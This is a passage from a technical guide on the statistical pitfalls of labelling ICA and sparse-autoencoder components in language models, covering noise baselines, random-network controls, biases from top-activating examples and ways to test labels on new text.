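4. Compute the kurtosis of the resulting components on the rows used for the fit and on newly drawn ones.

Liu and Han normalise each activation before fitting, so the mean and covariance for step 3 should come from the normalised activations. The surrogate fit shows how much kurtosis the search can create by itself, while the held-out half shows how much of a real component's kurtosis remains on text not used in the fit.

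### How much kurtosis noise can supply

A short calculation shows how serious the problem can be. Take $n$ rows of Gaussian noise in $m$ dimensions and whiten them. Each coordinate then has a mean square of 1, so the squared length of a row averages $m$. Now choose the direction of one particular row, $u = z_1/\|z_1\|$. That row's score is its own length, about $\sqrt m$, while the other rows have nearly Gaussian scores with a variance just below 1. In the average of the fourth powers, the chosen row contributes $m^2/n$ and the others contribute about 3. Subtracting 3 leaves

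$$\kappa(u) \approx \frac{m^2}{n}.$$

| Rows | 768 dimensions (GPT-2 Small) | 2,304 dimensions (Gemma 2 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 590 | too few rows |
| 10,000 | 59 | 531 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 5.3 |

With 1,000 rows the approximation is slightly too high. The chosen row accounts for so much of the variance that the others have a variance of only 0.23, which lowers the excess kurtosis to 587. With a million rows in 768 dimensions, some rows are longer than average by chance, and choosing the longest gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.9. The highest value among 32,768 random directions in such noise would be about 0.02. An ICA fit could therefore have much higher excess kurtosis than random directions even if the data had no structure.

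Many components can have this property at once, because different rows of noise are nearly perpendicular. If $n$ is much larger than $m$, re-orthogonalising the directions of $m$ rows reduces each row's score on its own component by about 15 per cent on average. The excess kurtosis depends on the fourth power of this score, so about half of it remains. With 10,000 rows of noise in 768 dimensions, the components in a complete set could have excess kurtosis values of around 30.

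These figures show what is attainable, but FastICA may not return such directions. It may stop at another optimum, and when it uses the hyperbolic tangent, it gives a single extreme row much less weight than kurtosis does. Only fitting the actual pipeline to surrogate data can show what it does. Still, the calculation is reason enough not to trust high kurtosis from a fit to 1,000 activations, even though most GPT-2 layers converged at that sample size.

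ICA researchers call this problem overlearning. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes two forms of it in artificial signals and in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. With too few samples, ICA produces components that are nearly flat apart from one spike. In signals that change slowly, the spike widens into a bump. Activations from text resemble these slowly changing signals because those from the same document have much in common.

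A whole document can therefore have the same effect as a single row. Suppose a document supplies 100 of a million tokens, about the average in Liu and Han's sample, and its whitened activations share a common part that accounts for half of their squared length. In GPT-2 Small, all 100 tokens then score about $\sqrt{384} = 19.6$ along the direction of that part, and the excess kurtosis is about 15, or 25 times as high as for a single row. For Gemma 2 2B it would be about 133. A Gaussian surrogate with independent rows would not show this kind of overlearning at all, so the held-out half should consist of different documents.

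Some of Liu and Han's components have clearly passed a small test of this kind. One in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which they labelled "gaming language", has an excess kurtosis of 31. It scored 21.5 and 16.4 on two sentences about game tactics that the annotators wrote, and 0.2 and −0.3 on two similar sentences about a dinner and an office. A direction fitted to one row of noise would usually score between −2 and 2 on any new token. Liu and Han present this component as a representative case, so we can't infer from it how many others would pass. Computing kurtosis on held-out documents would test all the components at once.

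Projection pursuit, an older family of methods that search for unusual-looking directions, has the same problem. In *Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) proved that when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of rows, even structureless Gaussian data have directions along which the scores look clearly non-Gaussian. If the number of rows grows much faster than the number of dimensions, the scores along every direction approach a Gaussian distribution.

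Kurtosis can be high even when the distribution as a whole looks Gaussian. With 100,000 rows in 768 dimensions, the direction of a single row has an excess kurtosis of 5.9, although the other 99,999 scores follow a bell curve. So it helps to check how many tokens account for a component's kurtosis. If a few tokens, or one document, contribute most of the sum of fourth powers, a high value is weak evidence of a general pattern.

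### When there are no tokens to hold out

Liu and Han also fitted ICA to token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Each row of the data is one vocabulary entry. GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, so the direction of a single token can reach an excess kurtosis of about 12 in noise. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 256,000 entries but three times as many dimensions, the figure is about 21.

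The embedding matrix already contains the entire vocabulary, so a researcher can't collect more rows, and in one sense there is no sampling problem. If a component singles out one token, that is a fact about the matrix. But every row of a random matrix also has a direction that singles it out, so the component is no evidence that the model has organised its vocabulary.

A Gaussian surrogate is still possible, because it needs only a random matrix of the same size with the same mean and covariance. If components fitted to that matrix rarely have an excess kurtosis above 12, a component from the real data with an excess kurtosis of 100 reflects something the Gaussian matrix lacks. The number of tokens responsible for the kurtosis also helps distinguish the two, since a single token supplies about 80 per cent of the sum of fourth powers in noise with 50,257 rows, while a component for surnames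 or past-tense verbs should draw on many tokens.

One can also fit ICA to half of the vocabulary and score the other half, which tests whether a pattern extends to tokens that were not used to define it. However, halving the number of rows doubles the kurtosis that noise can produce, to about 23 for GPT-2. The split also works badly for small groups of tokens. If a component represents the four spellings of one word, with and without a capital or a leading space, the held-out half may contain only one or two of them, or none.

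### Reconstruction without the structure

Explained variance, a common measure of success for SAEs, can also be high on noise. McCann reported that an SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in matched Gaussian noise, though he had apparently trained it on real activations and did not retrain it on the noise. The network was also tiny, with 64 dimensions, and he had trained it on sequences of brackets.

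The SAE may have reconstructed the noise well because it had eight times as many components as the network had dimensions, and only a penalty to keep the number of active components low. Such an SAE can rebuild an unfamiliar vector by activating more components than usual. A comparison with noise should therefore report how many components were active as well as how well the SAE rebuilt its input. Fitting a new SAE to the noise would instead show how well the training procedure can do when there is no sparse structure to learn.

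In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the real activations but restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 components on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline they fixed the writing vectors at random values, and in another they fixed the reading vectors. In a third, they let the writing vectors change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

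With about 160 active components per token, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 79 per cent with restricted writing vectors, 58 per cent with fixed writing vectors and 60 per cent with fixed reading vectors. For BatchTopK SAEs, a language model used each component's label to predict which passages activated it. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the ordinary SAE and 88 per cent for the one with restricted writing vectors. With fixed reading vectors, only about 30 per cent of components scored above 0.7.

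Another test used the single component that best separated texts in one category, such as a particular programming language, from other texts. With 225 active components, both the ordinary SAE and the one with fixed random writing vectors reached an accuracy of 0.70, against 0.50 for guessing. The SAE with fixed reading vectors reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary is partly responsible, because some of its tens of thousands of components will match a category by chance. Picking the best of many candidates raises the score even if none has learned the category, which is similar to the problem with kurtosis.

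The last test was to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example moving Paris to Japan while keeping the language its people speak. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 with 160 or more active components. The restricted version matched those scores and reached 0.78 at one setting, but fixed writing vectors scored only 0.57 to 0.62.

Korznikov and colleagues fairly conclude that passing these tests isn't sufficient evidence of a meaningful decomposition. But the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs depends mostly on the version whose writing vectors can still move, and that version can learn a good deal about the data. Each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a lot in 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions usually have cosines of about 0.02. A vector that starts perpendicular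 to a target direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The dictionary also contains so many random starts that the one nearest the target has a cosine of about 0.1 with it, and from there a vector can reach 0.68.

Even when the writing vectors are fixed, training adjusts the reading vectors, which determine what tokens activate a component, so a component can learn to detect a topic while writing along a random direction. The fully fixed baselines did clearly worse on the figures above, except in the category test. The experiments are a good reason to include such baselines when evaluating a new kind of SAE, and to report how far each vector may move, but they don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

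A null control detects procedures that find structure where none exists. To test whether SAEs miss structure that does exist, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known vectors, with 20 active on average. When all the vectors were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the vectors; BatchTopK found only three at a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the vectors. When some vectors were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

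### Label scores on untrained networks

Artificial noise differs from real activations in many ways, so it is often easy to get better results on real activations than on noise. A network with random weights is a stricter control because it processes the same text through the same architecture. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each model.

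In one control, Heap and colleagues replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. They also used the models' weights from before training. In the last control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

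One language model wrote labels for 100 components of each SAE, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens activated the component. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped across layers. Scores for the control with inconsistent token vectors were close to chance. SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

The paper's title is broader than this evidence. In the smallest models, randomised networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of a one-layer transformer in which label scores separated trained from random networks well, and work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained network than in a random one. The results also depend on how the network is randomised. On some measures, the networks with noise matched to the trained weights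 were closer to the trained model than the networks with their original starting weights were. Matching the size of the weights keeps some information from training, so researchers should state which random network they used as the control.

A defender of label scores can reply that the scores were correct. If an SAE component responds only to the word "after", then "the word 'after'" is an accurate label, whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues' results support this reading. For each component they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples, using the entropy

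$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the component's total activation that falls on token $t$. A component that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth, so their components mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

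The reply supports using the scores to measure how well labels describe components. But a high average label score doesn't justify the common inference that the components reflect learned structure, because random networks can also have many components that are easy to describe. Entropy can't replace the label score either, because it was consistently high in the control with inconsistent token vectors, where the labels were nearly useless. A component with high entropy and an accurate label is better evidence of learned structure than a component with just one of these properties.

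### Reproducibility on an untrained network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable components fell sharply, and most components were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. SAEs trained on the random network could still get high label scores. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which label scores alone would not have done reliably.

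It is slightly puzzling that few components on the random network return in every run, if SAEs on such networks mostly learn single tokens. The size of the vocabulary may explain this. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the SAEs had 16,384 components, so most tokens can't have a component of their own. In a trained network, related words have similar vectors, which can lead different runs to group the same words together. Random vectors lack this structure, so each run may divide the rarer tokens differently. One could test this explanation by checking whether the few stable components on the random network belong to the most common tokens.

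If components for very common tokens recur whether or not the network was trained, reproducibility is only limited evidence of learning. The experiment compares the overall shares of stable components in trained and random networks, so it can't establish that any particular component is reliable. The contrast also depends on the method, because PCA has no random start and would be just as reproducible on a random network.

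### What a component in an untrained network shows

A random network has learned nothing, but its input is still ordinary text. Some words are more common than others, words occur in set phrases, and a document about football repeats the same vocabulary. Because layers add to the token's initial vector, information about the token can survive even if every layer computes something arbitrary. Attention with random weights also mixes in some information from earlier tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of text, but they leave open which.

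A rough calculation shows how much kurtosis token identity can produce without any learning. Suppose that an untrained network gives each token a random vector in 768 dimensions, and that one word makes up a proportion $p$ of all tokens. If the other tokens spread evenly in all directions with a variance of 1, the variance along this word's vector is about $1 + 768p$. After rescaling to unit variance, the word's squared score is $768/(1+768p)$, and the excess kurtosis is about

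$$\kappa \approx p\left(\frac{768}{1+768p}\right)^2.$$

For a word that makes up one token in a thousand, the score is about 21 and the excess kurtosis about 190. The "after" component that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small scores −22.4 on its word and has an excess kurtosis of 298. These values are too similar to show that GPT-2 learned the component during training. A Gaussian surrogate would not have raised this doubt, because it has no repeated words and so can't produce such high values from a million rows.

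The "after" component still detects the word, and a later layer of the trained network may well use it. If the same component appears in untrained networks, that undermines the claim that training was needed to produce it, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses it.

Looking for the same component in a random network requires comparing scores on the same tokens, since the two networks don't share coordinates. For each trained component, one can record the highest absolute correlation with any component of the random network. A single random network gives little idea of how much this varies, so several are better. If $b$ of $K$ random networks show an effect at least as large as the trained network does, for instance in the average entropy of its components, a standard estimate of the p-value is

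$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}.$$

A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. The test treats the trained network as one more random network, which is a sensible null hypothesis for a statistic of a whole network. It doesn't give a p-value for a component that the researcher picked because it looked interesting.

Partly randomised networks can narrow down where a component comes from. If it survives when the embeddings are trained but every layer is random, the embeddings may be enough to explain it. If it disappears only when the researcher randomises one particular layer, that layer probably contributes to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends partly trained checkpoints, which can show when a component first appears. A component for scientific citations that is absent from the random networks and appears halfway through training is much more likely to have been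 learned than one for "after" that was there from the start.

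## Reading a component's top-activating tokens

A component can be well determined, converged and reproducible and still have no name. Researchers usually name a component by reading its top-activating tokens and looking for a pattern, and later users often see only the name.

### From scores to a label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a collection of text and compute the component's score on every token.
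2. Sort the tokens by score.
3. Show the highest few, each with some of the text around it.
4. Name what they have in common.

A person or a language model can do the last step. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B label each SAE component from 40 examples, each 32 tokens long. They estimated that labeling a million components this way costs $200, which explains why people rarely label large dictionaries by hand.

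A list of top-activating tokens shows what kind of token gets the component's most extreme scores in this collection. That is enough to reject some labels. If half of the top twenty tokens have nothing to do with law, the label "legal language" is wrong or incomplete. But the list can't show whether other legal passages also score high, because it leaves out tokens that fit the label but score near zero. *DECODE* (2026) notes that top-activating examples don't test whether a label is specific to them. The list also covers very few of the scores, since twenty tokens out of a million are only 0.002 per cent.

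### How little of a component the top can represent

Suppose an ICA component has mean zero and unit variance, and that one word makes up one token in 1,000 and always scores 15. In a million tokens the word occurs 1,000 times, so it fills the top twenty and would fill a top 500 as well. Its contribution to the variance is

$$0.001 \times 15^2 = 0.225,$$

or 22.5 per cent. The other 77.5 per cent comes from tokens that the list doesn't show.

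If the scores of those other tokens follow a bell curve, the share of high-scoring tokens that the word accounts for depends heavily on what counts as high:

| Tokens scoring above | Share that are the word |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8% |

The label is therefore perfect for someone who uses the component as a detector with a threshold of 5, but nearly useless for explaining a score of 2. Excess kurtosis, which is about 49 here, does not reveal this problem. The word accounts for 97 per cent of the sum of fourth powers, so kurtosis depends on the same few tokens as the list.

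The hidden part could also have its own pattern. A topic that covers a tenth of all tokens and gives each a score of 2 would contribute 40 per cent of the variance, more than the word does, but none of those tokens would appear at the top of the list. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, compares labels based on top examples to naming water "the drowning liquid". An SAE removes much of this background by setting small scores to zero, but the remaining scores can still cover a wide range.

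### Labels that ignore the middle of the range

In image networks, it is easy to see how the inputs that activate a neuron change with activation strength. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron whose highest activations come from pictures of snow and whose lower ones come from pictures of dogs. Methods that used only the top examples missed the dogs. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that its labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but that images sampled from the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only loosely related to the labels.

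SAE components for text can behave the same way. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a component from a network that sorts news texts into categories. The component scores highest on words such as "bombs" and "weapons" and responds more weakly to "troops", "threat" and "states". A label such as "weapons" is too narrow for the weaker group, although "armed conflict" might cover most of it.

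Paulo and colleagues compared two labels for the same component. The top-activating examples led to a narrow label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also included "buff" and "Buffy". When a language model used the labels to decide which passages activated the component, it was right 74 per cent of the time with the narrow label and 93 per cent with the broad one.

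Sampling the whole range of activations can also hide a real pattern. For another component, the label based on the top examples, about food and leftovers, was right 89 per cent of the time. The label based on examples from the whole range was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and it was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Across more than 500 components, labels based on top examples were more accurate on passages that didn't activate the component and less accurate on passages that activated it weakly.

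The top examples leave out a component's lower activations, which may also affect the network's output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked different ranges of neurons' activations in an image network. Masking lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest. The lowest range had similar labels for most neurons, such as "sky or blue", so activations there may matter without having a specific meaning. These results may not hold for language models, but they are a reason to examine lower activations there too.

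### Labels that depend on the text collection

A list can also change completely when the text changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and took one vector of 768 numbers for each sentence from the last layer. They listed the ten sentences from each collection with the highest values on single coordinates, or neurons. For neuron 221, three of the collections would each have supported a different, convincing label. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences reported events and began with a date, and the top sentences from a sample of novels described characters taking documents and other objects out of pockets and bags.

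Other neurons behaved similarly, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This is partly because the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Different kinds of sentence therefore activate the same direction most strongly in each region.

Some directions did track the same tokens in every collection, but far fewer than you would expect from looking at a single collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection into fifths by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs. For about 1.6 per cent of pairs, it rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If trends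 in different collections were unrelated, this figure would be about 0.06 per cent.

These results concern whole-sentence vectors and single neurons in an old model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, and reports that their top prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile. That standard is easy to meet, and the paper concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

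*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the same SAE components separately on The Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and program code, and scored the labels in four ways. On Pythia-160M, consistent differences between components accounted for at most 15 per cent of the variation in scores, so a component with a good label on one collection often had a poor one on another.

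Much of this is probably noise, although it resembles the BERT result. Agreement was often just as poor when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection. The wording of the labels also stayed similar across collections, at least by an automatic measure. They changed the text used to write labels and the text used to score them at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether a label written from web text fails on code.

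*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines components of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some of these, in the middle layers, resemble neuron 221 more closely. They stay active over long stretches and seem to track the main idea of the text. One such component tracked facts about a casino in one text and healthcare in another.

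These components often come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each direction of a pair while it continued a text, and a language model judged which component's examples the continuation resembled more. The judgement was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The researchers can't rule out that the components have a fixed meaning too abstract to describe, but even if they do, a precise label from one text would mislead anyone who applied it to another.

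The text collection also determines which components get a list of top-activating tokens at all. In an SAE with 131,000 components on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. With a version of The Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent were never active.

### Two ends with one label

An ICA score can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two ends may respond to different things. Sorting by absolute score can mix the ends in one list, and a reader may invent a vague theme that covers both. Sorting only by positive score leaves out the negative end. For example, the "after" component of GPT-2 Small scores about −22 on the word "after", so a list of its highest positive scores would probably not contain that word.

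In one pair that Sun and colleagues found, from a text about a casino, one SAE component tracked facts about the casino and the other tracked the search for a buyer. The two components lie at opposite ends of nearly the same line through activation space. An ICA component along that line would have a different topic at each end, so a single label would have to describe both.

Liu and Han therefore label each end separately, but in their random sample of components they labelled only the end with the strongest example. The other end doesn't always need a label. In the worked example with one frequent word, the negative scores are the lower half of a bell curve, so any theme in the twenty most negative tokens would be a coincidence. Each end's share of the sum of fourth powers shows whether it has extreme scores to explain.

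### Lists that come from one document

Twenty tokens from one document will usually look coherent, because they share a topic and a style. Copies of the same document have the same effect. If the dataset contains dozens of copies of a software licence, as it did for the false "legal language" component, the same token from each copy can fill the whole list. If the copies differ slightly, they look like independent examples.

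*FADE* (2025), a method for evaluating labels, ranks text samples using only the highest-scoring token from each. This prevents one sample from filling the list, but copies of a text in different samples still count separately, as do samples cut from the same long document. *FADE* then draws examples from the top 1,000 samples instead of taking the very highest, so that a few outliers don't determine the label.

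A few unusual texts can also dominate the lists of many components. Among the Quora questions, Bolukbasi and colleagues found one about a rap lyric in the top ten of 56 different neurons. The 1 per cent of questions farthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when they removed these questions, and even when they removed the most distant 10 per cent, so the repetition of outliers across lists does not explain why the lists look meaningful.

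### Patterns that lie in earlier text

In a language model like GPT-2, the activation at a token depends on all the text before it. Readers who see one highlighted token may look for the pattern there, although the cause may be several sentences earlier. Liu and Han describe one component that responds when a text repeats an earlier section header, and another that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives. For such components, the highlighted tokens may have nothing in common.

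Their effective receptive field (ERF) measures how far back in the text a component's evidence lies. For each example, they find the shortest stretch of text, ending at the highlighted token, that brings the component back into the top 15 with its original sign. They average this length over the examples, typically about 20, whose scores have the same sign as the component's strongest score and more than half its absolute value. If no stretch of up to 11 tokens brings the component back, the example counts as 11. Halving the number of components can distort the ERF.

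An ERF of 1 means that the token alone is enough. Four of their components show the range:

| Working label | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| After | 1.0 | 298 |
| Scientific research, citation | 2.0 | 33 |
| Gaming language | 3.2 | 31 |
| Repetition of a prior section header | 7.7 | 23 |

The limit of 11 makes long values hard to interpret. If five examples need three tokens each and five fail at every length (counted as 11), the average is 7, although no example needed seven tokens. The true average would be higher. Very short pieces may also fail because models often process the first token of an input unusually.

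In the three models Liu and Han studied, the rank correlation between ERF and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50, so components with high kurtosis tend to be local. Local components are easier to name because the list shows everything they respond to. A researcher who starts with the highest-kurtosis components, or keeps only those that are easy to label, will therefore get a biased picture of the layer, with too many words and short phrases and too few long-range patterns.

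Some of this correlation arises because kurtosis depends on how often a component is active. A score that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 95, but one that is 1 on one token in ten has an excess kurtosis of only about 5. Components that follow a topic through whole passages are active on many tokens, which lowers their kurtosis even when their meaning is clear. Liu and Han report only a correlation and don't claim that locality causes high kurtosis.

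Text after the highlighted token can also mislead a reader. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that ends by contrasting a bank "with counters, accounts, and vaults" and "a bank of earth holding the river in place". At the last "bank", the strongest components in GPT-2 Small include several for finance. These components fit the text so far, because the model has processed "accounts, and vaults" but not yet "of earth". They look like errors to a reader who has seen the rest of the sentence. Hiding the later text while choosing a label avoids this mistake.

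Showing more of the earlier text also helps. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token examples, which can't show a cause 100 tokens back, and left components with such distant causes for later work. For components of attention layers, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gave raters the earlier tokens that contributed most to each high score, along with the top 20 examples and random examples from lower in the score range.

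### A better way to sample

Most of these errors come from choosing examples only by how high they score, so the remedy begins with the sample:

1. Remove duplicate and near-duplicate documents, and take at most one token per document.
2. Treat the positive and negative ends of an ICA component separately.
3. Divide each end into bands by score, draw tokens at random from each band, and report how many tokens the band contains.
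4. Repeat this with a second collection of a different kind.
5. Report the share of tokens in each band that fit the label.

The choice of bands affects which tokens the reader sees. *DECODE* uses 20 examples per SAE component, five from each quarter of its activating examples. For the ICA component with one frequent word, the top quarter of all scores in a million tokens contains 250,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are the word, so five random draws would include it only 2 per cent of the time. Bands of equal width in score would reveal the word, but they give a handful of extreme tokens as much space as thousands of ordinary ones. The forum post on Anthropic's work therefore suggests giving the percentage of activations next to each band, which takes almost no work to add.

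Estimating the share of tokens that fit the label also requires a random sample. If 20 tokens drawn at random from a score band all fit, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on the share is 86 per cent. The top 20 tokens can't be used for this estimate, even if they all fit, because they were selected by score. For the one-word component, an accurate description might be "the word, for scores above 5; no known pattern below 2". This is less memorable than a one-word label, but it shows users the range of scores in which the label works.

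Checking a label against a second collection of text takes some judgement, because the collection may not contain what the label describes. Novels, for example, contain no Python indentation. If an indentation component's highest scores in novels are on dialogue, the label needs revising, unless those scores are so low that they belong to a different band.

### "The top examples are coherent, so the component is one concept"

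This inference depends on four premises:

1. The top examples really share a pattern.
2. An arbitrary direction would not produce such a list.
3. The pattern that the reader noticed is what raises the score.
4. Lower scores and other texts follow the same pattern.

Readers can see patterns that aren't there. In the BERT study, two annotators both found a pattern in 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of ten sentences, and only one of them found a pattern in another 38 per cent. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others. But annotators agreed far more often about top-activating sentences than about random ones, so they can't have imagined most of the patterns.

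The same study contradicts the second premise. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew random directions in BERT's activation space and listed the ten sentences that activated each one most. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82 per cent) and 20 of 25 neurons (80 per cent), without knowing which lists were top-activating sentences and which were random sentences. The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they don't show that BERT had a concept for each random direction.

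A list of top-activating sentences can be coherent because similar sentences lie close together. Suppose the sentences form 100 tight clusters, one per topic. In any direction, some cluster lies farthest along, and its sentences fill the top of the list. With 768 directions, each topic would come first in about eight lists on average, though those directions need not have any special connection with it.

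Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means they are identical, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference supports the explanation, but the overlaps are too small to establish that closeness is the main cause.

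Sentence vectors in BERT may be a special case, and there is evidence that random directions fail stricter tests. Paulo and colleagues labelled the components of an SAE with random weights and tested the labels on passages from the whole activation range. The labels recognised activating passages with a median accuracy of 54 per cent, against 51 per cent for random labels and about 75 per cent for labels of trained SAEs. So labels can separate trained components from arbitrary directions when they are used to predict which passages activate a component, even if they don't reliably separate trained networks from untrained ones. But a reader who has only the top examples doesn't have those predictions.

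An easy control is to mix the lists for real components with lists for random directions in the same activations, then ask readers to look for patterns without knowing which lists are which. If readers find patterns equally often in both kinds of list, coherence is no evidence for the components. If they find many more in the lists for real components, that supports the second premise for that model and layer.

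The third and fourth premises can fail even for components that pass this control. The third fails for the section-header component if a reader names it after the highlighted tokens, and the fourth fails for the neuron for snow and dogs. Both components can still be useful. For example, someone who needs to find pictures of snow can use the neuron with a high threshold, but can't conclude that a mid-range activation means the network has detected snow.

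## Testing a label on new text

A label is a prediction that the component will have a large score on unexamined tokens that fit the label and a small score on other unexamined tokens. The top-activating tokens can't test this prediction because the reader has already used them to choose the label.

### Contrastive prompts

The simplest way to get new text is to write it. A contrastive test pairs a sentence that should activate the component with one that should not, keeping the differences between them as few as possible. Liu and Han tested their "after" component in GPT-2 Small with two such pairs. A component's rank at a token is its place among all components by absolute score.

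| Sentence | Word scored | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I went outside to play after I finished my homework. | after | −22.4 | 1 |
| The puppy ran after the ball. | after | −22.7 | 1 |
| I went outside to play when I finished my homework. | when | −1.0 | 18 |
| The puppy ran through the ball. | through | +1.5 | 21 |

The component responds to "after" both in the first sentence, where it refers to time, and in the second, where it refers to pursuit, so it responds to the word rather than to one of its meanings. It does not respond to "when", which also introduces a clause about time, so it does not respond to such clauses in general. The four sentences don't show whether it responds to "afterwards" or to a capitalised "After". Each additional pair of sentences can rule out another possible label.

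Controls are most informative when they nearly fit the label. Another component, labelled "Scientific research, Citation", scored −9.5 and −16.0 on two entries in the style of a reference list, and 0.1 on an ordinary sentence about the team that published the Transformer paper. That sentence is about scientific research, so the near-zero score counts against the "Scientific research" part of the label.

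Liu and Han's annotators revised a label until it agreed with the top examples and the test prompts. This is a good way to find a label, but a fair test of it requires keeping the label fixed and using new prompts, because the earlier ones were used to revise it.

Two quantities describe how well a label does on new text. For a cut-off $c$ on the score,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tokens beyond } c \text{ that fit the label}}{\text{all tokens beyond } c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{tokens beyond } c \text{ that fit the label}}{\text{all tokens that fit the label}}.$$

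A list of top-activating tokens gives some idea of precision at a very high cut-off, but no idea of recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests something close to recall by checking how often a component is active on newly generated passages that are meant to activate it. Eight of the SAE components studied had automatic label scores above 0.9 but were active on none of their generated passages. For three of these, the passages may be at fault, because they began immediately with the relevant text. Other components were often active on their generated passages but had low label scores, and most of those looked interpretable to the researchers.

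### Detection and fuzzing

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so large studies use a language model to test labels. Paulo and colleagues introduced two such tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the model reads a label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the component. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model judges whether every marked token fits the label. One of their examples has a label about the tight end, a position in American football. The marked tokens fit the label in a passage with "tight end" marked, but not in another football passage with "about" and "men" marked. Fuzzing can therefore catch a label that describes the right passages but the wrong tokens.

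SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, has a detection score of this kind. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, the score for $M$ passages is the share that the model predicts correctly,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m],$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if passage $m$ activates the component and $\hat y_m$ is the prediction. The result depends on the mix of passages. If 10 of 14 are inactive, a model that always answers "no" gets 0.71.

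A good score on a balanced set can also hide poor precision on ordinary text. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90 per cent of active passages and 90 per cent of inactive ones, but only one ordinary passage in a hundred activates the component. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the model will select 90 active ones and 990 inactive ones, so only about 8 per cent of the passages it selects will be active.

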